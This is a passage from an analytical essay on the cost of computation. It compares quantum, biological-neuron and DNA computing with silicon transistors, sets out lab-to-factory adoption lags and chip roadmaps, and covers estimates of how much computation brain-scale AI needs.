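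Nobody can buy logical gates at this price. A well-protected logical qubit of the type Babbush and colleagues describe needs nearly 2,000 physical qubits, and the Falcon has 27. The estimate also excludes the thousands of ordinary processor cores that a large quantum computer may need to interpret its error checks.

At these prices, a quantum computer would be cheaper only for searches of more than 10²⁶ candidates. With 1,000 operations per candidate, a search of that size would cost $100 billion on either a quantum or a classical computer. If logical gates became a thousand times cheaper, the break-even point would fall to 10²⁰ candidates and the search would cost $100,000, but a quantum computer with 10-microsecond gates would take three years to finish it.

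No plausible price would make a quantum computer competitive with conventional chips for ordinary arithmetic. The machine with 10,000 logical qubits performs about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second. To match a B300 that delivers 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, it would have to rent for less than a millionth of a dollar a year.

### Better materials for ordinary chips

Quantum computers could still make computation cheaper by helping engineers improve transistors. The electrons in a material follow the same quantum rules as qubits. An ordinary computer needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes to describe 50 interacting two-state particles exactly, and each additional particle doubles the number. A quantum computer needs only one qubit per particle. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications, because the speedup can be exponential and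 there is little data to load.

These calculations would probably need 10⁹ to 10¹² operations, the range *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives for broadly useful machines. At 170 microseconds per gate, a billion gates in sequence take two days and a trillion take more than five years. At 10 microseconds per gate, they would take three hours and four months, respectively. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) also treats gate speed as an important limit, since ordinary computers have good approximate methods for many molecules.

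*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) points out that finding a system's ground state, its state of lowest energy, is believed to be hard even for quantum computers. They can, however, efficiently find states from which small changes no longer lower the energy, a task that is probably hard for ordinary computers. Such states may be enough for many materials, since real materials also settle into them as they cool.

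Quantum simulation is most likely to help with materials whose electrons interact strongly, because the approximations that ordinary computers use often fail for them. These include some superconductors that work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If a simulation led to one that manufacturers could pattern into small, reliable junctions, the minimum power needed to remove each watt of heat from superconducting logic would fall from 74 watts to about 3. Manufacturers would still have to learn to make the material on wafers, and the low density of superconducting circuits would remain a problem.

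## Living neurons and DNA as computing material

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single B300 accelerator draws 1,400 watts, and no current accelerator can do everything a brain does. This is the best argument for looking beyond the transistor. Most of the savings claimed for new devices are projections, but the brain already works, so brain-scale computation at such low power must be physically possible.

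### What a 20-watt brain proves

The brain's 20 watts would cost about a sixth of a cent an hour at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a low price for the operations a brain performs, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computation, and the brain's other costs are not a guide to a product's. A brain builds itself out of food, takes about two decades to train, and relies on the body for cooling, nutrients and repairs.

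Nobody can copy what a brain has learned, because that knowledge is stored mainly in synapses, the connections between neurons, and no instrument can read or set all of them. Every new brain therefore has to learn from scratch. A developer can train an AI model once and copy its weights onto thousands of chips, which spreads the training cost over all the copies.

Neurons are slow too. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* puts their top firing rate at about 1,000 times a second, a millionth of a chip's clock rate. The brain makes up for this with a huge number of synapses working in parallel, but it can't go through years of experience in a week.

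### Is the brain near a physical limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency physically possible for a conventional computer of its size. If he is right, engineers can match the brain's efficiency only by building something very brain-like, and would then have little room for further improvement.

Cannell starts with the energy a bit needs to be reliable. A bit that holds only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 0.16 attojoules), is wrong almost half the time. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and making errors very rare takes about 1 electronvolt. He then treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and assumes a bit loses this energy at every tile. That works out to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, close to what wires on real chips use.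 By the same rule, the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt.

Synapses need about as much power. Each one multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, and the precision of this analog multiplication depends on how many charged particles it uses. Cannell calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, which adds a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the two minimums combined.

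*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these are engineering limits, not laws of physics. A circuit can store a bit with 1 electronvolt and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. By the post's calculation, a digital 8-bit multiplication could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog synapse needs about 6,000.

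The 0.32 electronvolt figure covers only the 16 input bits, so reaching it would require reversible logic. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has 320 gates, which would use about 830 electronvolts at the practical minimum of 100 kT per gate. Its wires would use more, so the multiplier would at best use one-seventh as much energy as the synapse. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, non-reversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

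His model of wires has a more serious problem. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* presents the winning replies from a contest that Cannell helped to fund. In one, Steven Byrnes points out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time. The wire is not passing a bit from tile to tile, so it has no reason to dissipate the Landauer energy at each one. Another reply considers a commercial coaxial cable, 100 meters long, that loses 0.9 watts as heat and could carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, well below Cannell's lower bound of 10. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip, but a law about wires in general would have to hold for it too. The contest's organizer, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, concluded that the tile model is probably invalid.

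Cannell's point about memory doesn't depend on the tile model. He estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits, and each synapse multiplies where its weight is stored. It would take about 430 B300s just to hold that many bits. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading them all once would take 5 kilojoules, so reading them 100 times a second would take 500 kilowatts.

Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents at the speed of a brain, on about 1 kilowatt each, because GPUs can share each fetched weight among many copies of a model. That is 50 to 100 times the power a brain uses, but a kilowatt of electricity costs only about 8 cents an hour. So a computer can be cheap to run without matching the brain's energy efficiency, even if Cannell is right about the physics.

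### Teaching a dish of neurons to play Pong

Some companies use real neurons rather than imitations. They grow the cells on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with tiny electrodes. Neurons signal with brief voltage pulses called spikes. An electrode can detect spikes from nearby cells and can trigger new ones with a small pulse.

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of mouse or human neurons to a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode encoded the position along one axis, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, encoded it along the other. Software counted the spikes in predefined regions of the culture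 and moved the paddle up or down depending on which regions were more active.

Nobody can adjust the synapses in a culture one at a time, so the experimenters trained it through feedback. The cells received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed. This method comes from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory applies to a dish of neurons, the cells should change their activity in ways that avoid the random pulses.

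The experimenters ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first five minutes with the rest. The number of hits per rally rose in both the mouse and the human cultures. It did not rise in any of the three controls: dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle that software moved at random. In the last 15 minutes, the cultures with feedback outperformed all three controls. In a second experiment, which varied the feedback, cultures improved during a session only if they received both the regular and the random pulses. They did not improve if a miss led to silence or had no consequence.

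The effect was real but small. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 69 rallies per session, or about one every 17 seconds. The original study counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The sessions with human neurons also came from only 11 cultures, so they were not fully independent. In the second experiment, performance did not improve significantly from one day to the next over three days, and a computer that has to relearn its task every day would be of little use.

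The task was also easy. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* notes that the ball appears to move more slowly than the paddle, so a culture might play perfectly just by moving the paddle toward the ball. Thirty neuroscientists criticized the original paper's language in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, to mean responsiveness to sensory input, but conceded that they had left out some earlier work. The argument over words has little bearing on whether neurons make good computers, which depends on how much they can learn and at what price.

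Khajehnejad and colleagues, several of them at Cortical Labs, compared the cultures with three standard learning algorithms. After 70 rallies each, the cultures outperformed the algorithms on several measures. But a computer can simulate 70 rallies in seconds and then play thousands more, while a culture needs 20 minutes to play 70. Learning from few examples is most valuable where examples are slow or difficult to collect, as they are for a robot that learns by handling real objects.

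### The price of a neuron-hour

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a successor to DishBrain that keeps the cells alive for up to six months. It holds about 800,000 neurons by most accounts, although Blackwell (2026) gives 200,000. According to heise's *CL1 is the first commercial computer with human brain cells*, the device draws about 20 watts. A human brain uses about the same power but has 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many. Almost all of the CL1's power goes to the pumps, heating and electronics that keep the neurons alive and connected.

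The most advanced task so far is the 1993 shooting game Doom. Gamma Interface (2026) reports that Sean Cole, an independent developer with no experience of biological computing, connected the game to the neurons in about a week. Blackwell quotes the creators comparing the neurons' play to that of "a beginner who's never seen a computer." Running the same software with random signals in place of the cells' spikes would be a good test of what the cells contribute.

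The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids, small balls of human brain tissue. In 2024 its platform had 16 of them, and access cost $500 a month. Each had about 10,000 neurons and lived for around 100 days. In 2025, researchers at the University of Bristol used such organoids to distinguish Braille letters. They stimulated the tissue with signals from a touch sensor and classified its responses, with 61 percent accuracy for one organoid and 83 percent for three combined.

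Renting a CL1 cost $300 a week in 2025, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026) lists it at $2,170 a month, or $1,600 each for ten units over six months. A single machine costs $35,000 to buy, but HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* lists them at $20,000 each in a rack of 30. The table scales the cost up from an assumed 800,000 neurons per machine to the number in a brain.

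| Basis | One CL1, per hour | Per million neurons, per hour | 86 billion neurons, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rent, TechRadar | $1.79 | $2.20 | $190,000 |
| 2026 rent, RoboHorizon | $2.97 | $3.70 | $320,000 |
| 2026 bulk rent, RoboHorizon | $2.19 | $2.70 | $240,000 |
| Rack price over five years, HotHardware, without cells or staff | $0.46 | $0.57 | $49,000 |

At the CL1's 2026 rent, a neuron costs about 0.0004 cents an hour. FinalSpark's price per neuron would be about the same if one customer could use all 16 organoids. Renting 107,500 CL1s would cost $320,000 an hour, which could instead rent about 44,000 B300s. Electricity for the CL1s would cost about $180 an hour, less than 0.1% of the rent.

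This is a weak basis for estimating the cost of a brain-sized biological computer. The CL1 is a laboratory instrument made in small numbers, and most of its price is for the equipment around the cells, so mass production could make it far cheaper. But 107,500 separate dishes have no connections between them and none of the organization that a brain develops as it grows. Growing the cells as one large piece of tissue would require blood vessels, because oxygen can't diffuse far enough to keep the center alive. The number of electrodes would also have to grow, since DishBrain's array had only one recording channel for every thousand or so cells.

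Even a perfect large culture would learn in real time, so if training took years and the cells died after six months, it would never finish. A manufacturer would need either cells that last for decades or a way to transfer what old cells had learned to new ones, and neither exists.

### Computing with strands of DNA

DNA computers use molecules in a liquid instead of cells or wires. A DNA strand is a sequence made from four kinds of bases, and two strands bind if their sequences are complementary. In the most common design, strand displacement, a gate consists of a long strand bound to a shorter one, with a few of the long strand's bases left exposed at one end. An input strand attaches to the exposed bases and then pushes the shorter strand off, base by base. The released strand can serve as the input to another gate. A high concentration of a strand stands for 1 and a low concentration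 for 0. In an AND gate, one input uncovers the place where the second can attach, and the second then releases the output.

DNA is appealing for computing because a huge number of strands can react at the same time. In 1994, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route that visited each of seven cities exactly once. Strands representing cities and roads joined at random to form an enormous number of routes, and Adleman filtered out the wrong ones. He estimated that the reactions could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, within a factor of 20 of the Landauer limit. But the filtering took about a week, and the amount of DNA needed grows exponentially with the number of cities. Juris Hartmanis, also a computer scientist, calculated that the DNA needed to solve the problem this way for 200 cities would weigh more than the Earth.

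Strand-displacement circuits avoid this exponential growth, but they are small and slow. In 2023, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University solved quadratic equations with a circuit of 30 gates made from about 500 strands. Such circuits typically take minutes to hours to produce an answer. Writing a new program means synthesizing new strands, which takes hours or days. Researchers read the result by measuring the glow of fluorescent molecules or by sequencing the DNA.

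Parallelism does not make up for this, because the copies of a circuit in a tube mix freely and all compute the same answer. A 30-gate circuit that takes two hours therefore performs only 30 useful gate operations in that time. Even if every copy could work on a different problem, matching a B300 would take nearly 2,000 liters of solution, by a rough calculation. A tenth of a milliliter, at a typical concentration of 100 nanomoles per liter, contains about 6 × 10¹² copies of each strand, so the circuits in it would together perform 2.5 × 10¹⁰ gate operations a second. With 64 gates to a 4-bit multiplication, that is about 400 million multiplications a second, compared with 7.5 × 10¹⁵ for a B300. Most gates also work only once, so the operator would have to replace the DNA every two hours.

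DNA circuits make more sense where the input is already a molecule. *Beyond Silicon* describes molecular logic for making diagnostic decisions directly in body fluids, with no electronic readout. Such a circuit doesn't need to convert a chemical signal into an electrical one, and an hour is an acceptable wait for a medical test result.

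## How long a new technology takes to replace the transistor

A device that works in a laboratory lowers the price of computation only after factories mass-produce it and customers switch to it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect this to take so long that a successor to the transistor has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching global scale by 2043.

They multiply three probabilities. The first is a 20 percent chance that, by about 2035, someone invents a device that factories can mass-produce and that beats the transistor on both cost and energy per floating-point operation. The second is a 5 percent chance that such a device is more than ten times better, which they consider the smallest margin that could quickly overcome silicon's advantages. The third is a 30 percent chance that manufacturers can then scale it up within 5 to 15 years. The product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

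The calculation requires an improvement of only one order of magnitude, although the essay requires five elsewhere, so the 0.3 percent includes devices that would fall far short of making human-level AI cheap.

### Silicon's head start

In 1960 a dollar bought one transistor. By 2022 the equivalent sum, about $10 after inflation, bought some 25 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare this progress to climbing a ladder, because sales of each generation of chips paid for the development of the next. The first transistors were expensive, but makers of hearing aids bought them because they were small. Missile and space programs later bought early integrated circuits for the same reason. A new switch that is worse than a silicon transistor has few such customers today. Investors must pay for its early generations, and its engineers must improve it without market feedback.

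Silicon also has factories that are already paid for, millions of trained workers, and software written for its chips. TSMC, like Nvidia, could cut its prices in response to a rival, since its gross margin was about 59 percent in mid-2022.

To show how these advantages add up, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine that an inventor solves every technical problem of DNA computing and unveils a chip in 2027. Getting it into an iPhone would still take years. The manufacturer would have to reach Apple's volumes, programmers would have to write compilers and convert existing software, and Apple would have to trust the supplier enough to depend on it for its main product. Even switching between kinds of transistor chip has been hard. Intel has struggled to sell graphics cards, and Microsoft has struggled to make Windows run on ARM processors, the type used in phones.

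### Predictions for 2047

In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked seven experts to describe the transistor of 2047, a hundred years after the first one was invented (reprinted in StatNano, 2022). Sri Samavedam of imec said that a new concept usually takes about 20 years to get from demonstration to manufacturing, and concluded that laboratories had already demonstrated the switches of 2047. Tsu-Jae King Liu of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped develop the FinFET, agreed. Her colleague Sayeef Salahuddin thought that nobody had invented the transistor of 2047 yet, though he believed researchers could already predict its shape.

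They disagreed less about the transistor's operating principle. Suman Datta of Georgia Tech expected a gate voltage to keep controlling the current, and Salahuddin said that transistors would remain "the most important computing element". None of those quoted expected quantum computers to challenge transistors by 2047.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give these views a lot of weight because researchers have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much will change. However, most of the seven had spent their careers improving transistors, and they may underrate technologies from other fields. Samavedam also limited his prediction to most general-purpose computing, so AI accelerators could still use a different device.

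Some predictions are very optimistic about transistors themselves. King Liu mentioned a density of 10 trillion transistors per square centimeter, about a thousand times that of an H100.

### From demonstration to mass production

The table compares the 20-year rule with past changes in chipmaking. Its dates come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and from a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Before 2043, will a leading-edge process node feature a new transistor design*. Where the earliest experiment only loosely resembled the final product, the table also gives a later starting point.

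| Change | Earliest start | Later start | Volume production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon (stretched crystal, faster electrons) | 1991 | – | 2003 | 12 |
| Shallow trench isolation (insulation between transistors) | 1983 | – | 1997 | 14 |
| Immersion lithography (printing circuits through water) | 1989 | – | 2007 | 18 |
| FinFET | 1987 | 1998 | 2011 | 24 or 13 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (printing with very short wavelengths) | early 1990s | 2006 | 2020 | over 25, or 14 |
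| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2006 | 2022 | 34 or 16 |
| Hafnium-oxide insulation under the gate | 1967 | late 1990s | 2007 | 40, or about 10 |

The median lag is 24 years from the earliest start and 14 years from the later one. Hafnium oxide shows why the starting point matters. Chipmakers had no reason to use it until the late 1990s, when the usual layer of silicon dioxide was becoming so thin that electrons leaked through. They then had a replacement in production within about a decade. Industry estimates quoted on the Manifold page range from 10 to 15 years, so Samavedam's 20 years is fairly cautious.

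All seven changes improved the way factories make field-effect transistors. Manufacturers could introduce each one on production lines that were already making chips for sale, and programmers did not have to do anything. A new kind of switch would probably take longer. The table also leaves out every idea that never reached production.

### Two rivals that lost to silicon

In the 1960s, IBM began working on computers made of superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, but the project fell behind schedule in developing a fast memory chip. IBM ended it in 1983 because it expected ordinary chips to close most of the performance gap by the time a machine was ready. Memory is still one of the main obstacles to superconducting computers.

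Gallium arsenide came closer to replacing silicon. Electrons move through it several times more easily than through silicon, and Hewlett-Packard had built logic circuits from it by 1974. Seymour Cray, who designed the fastest computers of the 1970s, chose it for the Cray-3. His company placed only one of these machines with a customer, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide makes a poor version of one of the two transistors in a CMOS pair, so its circuits used more power than silicon ones. Silicon circuits also kept getting faster.

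Both rivals had a speed advantage over silicon, but silicon improved every year. It now improves more slowly, so a new device has more time to catch up than IBM's or Cray's did.

### What chipmakers plan until 2041

The next major change on the industry's roadmap is the stacked CMOS pair, known as the CFET. Researchers demonstrated it in 2020, according to the Manifold question. In January 2026, imec's roadmap put it at about 2032, according to 大原's *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (2026). By the middle of the year, the date was 2033. In November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, gave 2036 for commercial use, as 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports. The expected date moved back four years between January and November, which increased the expected lag from demonstration to commercial use to 16 years.

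IBM is more hopeful. In June it showed its own stacked design and said production could start within five years, but no manufacturer has announced a date for volume production. TSMC's published demonstration is a simple test circuit of about 1,000 transistors.

聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* lists TSMC's planned processes through 2029, all of which refine its current kind of transistor. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia and AMD contributed to imec's roadmap, which continues to 2041. Blogspan's *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041* reports that semiconductors a few atoms thick first appear as the channel material in the final generation. Researchers demonstrated a good transistor made of one such material, molybdenum disulfide, in 2011, 30 years before the roadmap's date for adopting such materials.

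Work on these materials has moved beyond single devices. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, June 2026) reports that imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML made both kinds of CMOS transistor from them on a full-size wafer. They used standard production tools, and 94 percent of the devices worked. That is a good result for research, but at the same failure rate, a chip with as many transistors as an H100 would have almost 5 billion faulty ones.

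The roadmap implies modest gains in density. Between the generations planned for 2030 and 2038, the spacing of transistors falls from 42 to 39 nanometers and the height of a standard circuit cell falls from 98 to 50 nanometers, so cells of the same design would take up about half the area. The thousandfold increase that King Liu mentioned would require far faster progress.

Imec's roadmap shows what the largest chipmakers are preparing to build, and it includes no new kind of switch. Imec plans for CMOS, so the roadmap was unlikely to include an optical or superconducting processor. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* notes that new generations now arrive about every three years, so a successor that depends on these companies would have only five or six opportunities to enter production before 2043.

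### What the lag rules out

If a new device takes 20 years to go from laboratory to production, any device that reaches production by 2043 must have worked in a laboratory by 2023. With a lag of 14 years, the cutoff is 2029. Neither cutoff excludes the main candidates. Josephson logic dates from the 1960s, carbon nanotube transistors from 1998, and researchers had built optical multipliers and analog memory arrays well before 2023. The rule mostly excludes inventions no one has thought of yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use it that way, giving less than a 1 percent chance that an idea conceived in the next ten years will improve the transistor's efficiency more than tenfold and reach high-volume production within that decade.

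The 20-year lag between first demonstration and factory production is a weak guide for the older candidates. By that rule, carbon nanotube transistors should have reached factories in 2018, but manufacturers still cannot make them well enough. A forecaster has to judge whether a candidate's remaining problems can be solved, which is hard to infer from the time since its first demonstration.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also defend their estimate by pointing out that no technology has replaced the silicon transistor in 60 years. On its own, this base rate can't support a figure below 1 percent. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no replacements in three periods of 20 years, it gives a chance of 1 in 5 for the next period. Most of their confidence must therefore come from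 judgments about the candidates and how fast industry could adopt them.

In their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise forecasters to avoid extreme confidence without a strong argument, such as a law of physics. They cite a 1920 newspaper editorial that called spaceflight impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum, and add that experts have been just as wrong in promising technologies that never arrived. The limit of 60 millivolts per decade is a law of physics, but it applies to field-effect transistors, and a successor could escape it. Their case against successors is mostly economic, so an estimate of a few percent would fit their advice better than 0.3 percent.

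### Routes that avoid a direct contest

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't expect a successor to compete directly with silicon. It might first grow in a less important market, as ARM processors did in phones before they moved into laptops. It might also use infrastructure built for the older technology, as early cars used roads made for carriages. They think the most likely route is a chip made only for machine learning that fits into existing data centers, because then only one line of products has to change.

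A technology that succeeds in a niche may never spread beyond it. Gallium arsenide has been used profitably for decades in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, but it has never again been a serious competitor to silicon in logic. Optane, a fast memory that Intel and Micron announced in 2015, had Intel's backing and was used in data centers. It never sold enough to become cheap, and Intel dropped it in 2022.

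Using existing factories saves more time. Google designed its first TPU, an accelerator made of ordinary transistors, and had it running in its data centers within 15 months. Extropic's probabilistic chips and Vaire's reversible ones could in principle be developed about as quickly, since they too consist of ordinary transistors. Adding a new material to an existing process takes longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a magnetic sensor for disk drives that went from breakthrough to mass production in about five years, but that change only replaced a few thin layers with others.

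One favored successor is the tunnel transistor. It shares most of silicon's manufacturing process, and designers would use it much like the present transistor. The candidates that differ least from the present transistor could therefore arrive soonest. The tunnel transistor has nevertheless disappointed because controlling the tunneling takes very precise crystal layers, which are expensive to grow, according to a summary of expert opinion published by NNCTA.

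### AI companies as first customers

The lack of a market for early devices is less of a problem than it was in 2023. AI companies buy huge numbers of identical chips to run a few kinds of program, and employ people who can write software for unusual hardware. Jo De Boeck of imec says in Link Magazine's *chiprevolutie* that large buyers increasingly start from their own algorithms and want a say in the chip's design. Chips are so scarce that some buyers might accept an inferior accelerator if it were available.

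The possible reward is also large. A device that cut the $8.5 billion yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site by 10 percent would save $850 million a year. Jones reports that such costs are drawing investors to alternative chips, and that Great Sky's chief executive wants to put the company's superconducting devices in existing data centers.

Investment in new devices is still small. Neurophos, Snowcap and Great Sky have raised a combined $147 million, enough to pay for about six days of that one site. D-Matrix, whose chips do arithmetic inside memory made of ordinary transistors, raised $275 million in 2025, almost twice that amount.

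Share prices are a poor measure of how ready a technology is, whether they are high or low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took low investment as the clearest sign that no successor to the transistor was close. In April 2023, the quantum computing companies D-Wave and Rigetti were each worth about $60 million, 95 percent less than when they went public. By late 2025, investors valued each of them at billions of dollars, though quantum computers had come no closer to doing ordinary arithmetic cheaply.

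Companies developing alternative chips have also struggled. Mythic, whose chips compute with analog memory, ran out of money in 2022 after raising about $160 million, although it later found new investors. Graphcore raised about $700 million for an AI accelerator made of ordinary transistors but won few customers from Nvidia. SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Even experienced manufacturers need years to bring a process into production. Shilov reports in *GlobalFoundries VP details FDX Fusion technology, sporting 7nm-class performance without the need* that GlobalFoundries plans to start commercial production of a new version of its established process in 2028 and to reach high volume in 2030. Intel has decades of experience and nearly $16 billion in new money from the US government, SoftBank and Nvidia, but its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expects its factories to need years more to recover, according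 to Centrum.cz's *CEO Intelu*. He pointed out that TSMC needed 10 to 20 years to reach the top.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI systems might speed up the research. The Manifold question quotes a 2023 report by Tom Davidson on how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Under the report's suggested parameters, even an unlimited number of AI researchers as capable as humans would make hardware progress only about ten times faster. But Davidson thought that billions of them, thinking a thousand times faster than people and optimizing every experiment, could make it at least 20 times faster, and perhaps 100 times.

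Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AI systems would face the same difficulties as human engineers. Making a chip takes months, and engineers need the results of one run before they can plan the next. A standard reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production.

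Suppose that half of a 14-year lag goes to design, simulation, software and analysis, and the other half to making wafers, testing them and building factories. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes the first half ten times faster, the lag falls to 7.7 years. Even with infinitely fast AI it would still be seven years, unless better planning also reduced the number of experiments. If AI made the first half ten times faster and the physical work took half as long, the lag would fall to 4.2 years.

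These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that AI could bring a device from the laboratory to the factory before 2043 even if development began in the 2030s. Converting software, one of the slowest steps in the iPhone example, is the kind of work that AI already does well. AI also helps improve transistor chips, and every improvement raises the standard that a successor has to beat. Google, for example, has used AI since 2020 to arrange circuits on its TPUs.

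Davidson's larger speedups assume AI that can already replace human researchers, so a forecast of when hardware will be cheap enough to make such AI possible can't rely on them. They are more relevant if the first such systems work but cost too much for wide use, since those systems could then help develop cheaper hardware for later ones.

In January 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 57 percent chance that, before 2043, some new transistor design would go from demonstration to leading-edge production in under ten years. Hardly anyone had traded, so the estimate is weak evidence. The question also covers only changes to the transistor, which face fewer obstacles than a technology that would replace it.

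Faster adoption would not raise Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate by much. If manufacturers were certain to scale up any device that qualified, the third probability would rise from 30 to 100 percent, and the combined probability from 0.3 to 1 percent. Doubling all three probabilities would raise the combined probability to 2.4 percent. Reaching 10 percent would require probabilities such as 50, 40 and 50 percent.

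Their most important number is the 5 percent chance that a superior device is more than ten times better. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation, so a tenfold gain has to come mainly from cheaper hardware. Most of the candidates save energy but need larger or more expensive equipment to do the same work. A critic would have to identify a device that makes hardware much cheaper and argue that it could be ready for mass production by about 2035.

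## What a new substrate would do to the cost of brain-scale computation

How much computation human-level AI needs will determine whether transistors make it cheap or whether that takes a far better device. The usual yardstick is the human brain. Estimates of the computation needed to match it range from about 1e13 to 1e21 FLOP/s (1e13 means 10¹³), a difference of eight orders of magnitude. The low end is a small fraction of what one current accelerator delivers, while the high end would take hundreds of thousands of them.

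### How much the brain computes

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task a person can do. His main method counts the signals between neurons, and his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, synapses receive 1e13 to 1e15 spikes a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike received gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

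A model of the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires. This takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith is less sure about learning, which changes the synapses over time, but thinks it probably fits within the range too. He expects chemical messengers, glial cells and other kinds of signaling to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

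Other methods give a wider range of estimates. One starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does 1e9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, synapses or something else, so it would need 1e12 to 1e15. But neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals use 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 1e16 to 1e20. A similar calculation, which compares image-recognition software with the visual cortex, gives 1e13 to 3e17, using inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

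If every operation erased at least one bit, the Landauer limit would cap a 20-watt brain at about 7e21 operations a second. If every operation erased 500 bits, as an 8-bit digital multiplication does on Carlsmith's figures, the cap would be about 1e19. The brain may compute in ways that erase less, so neither figure is a strict limit. Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 1e21.

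Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think brain-scale computation takes 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They start from Cotra's 1e15 to 1e16 and add three orders of magnitude because real neurons are complicated. In one study, imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. They add two more orders of magnitude because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. They argue that counting only the spikes is like measuring a file's size by counting its 1s.

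Carlsmith scaled up the same single-neuron research to the whole brain and got 1e21 FLOP/s, or 1e10 per neuron. That is 10,000 times the per-neuron maximum in his preferred range. He gives the result little weight because the network had to reproduce the neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, and a smaller network may reproduce the neuron well enough for the brain to do its job.

The brain's energy supply is another reason for doubt. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts would supply enough ATP for about 1e20 operations a second if each used one molecule. At 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power one to ten useful operations, yet a single spike uses hundreds of millions of molecules. It is hard to believe that the brain gets so much useful arithmetic out of signals that use so much energy, although a digital computer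 might still need that much arithmetic to simulate them.

### Emulating a brain and matching its work

Simulating a system in detail can take far more computation than doing what the system does. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at up to 1.98 gigahertz. A simulation that performed one operation per transistor per clock cycle would need 1.6e20 FLOP/s. The chip itself performs about 1e15 16-bit FLOP/s, so using the simulation to estimate its computing power would give a figure 160,000 times too high.

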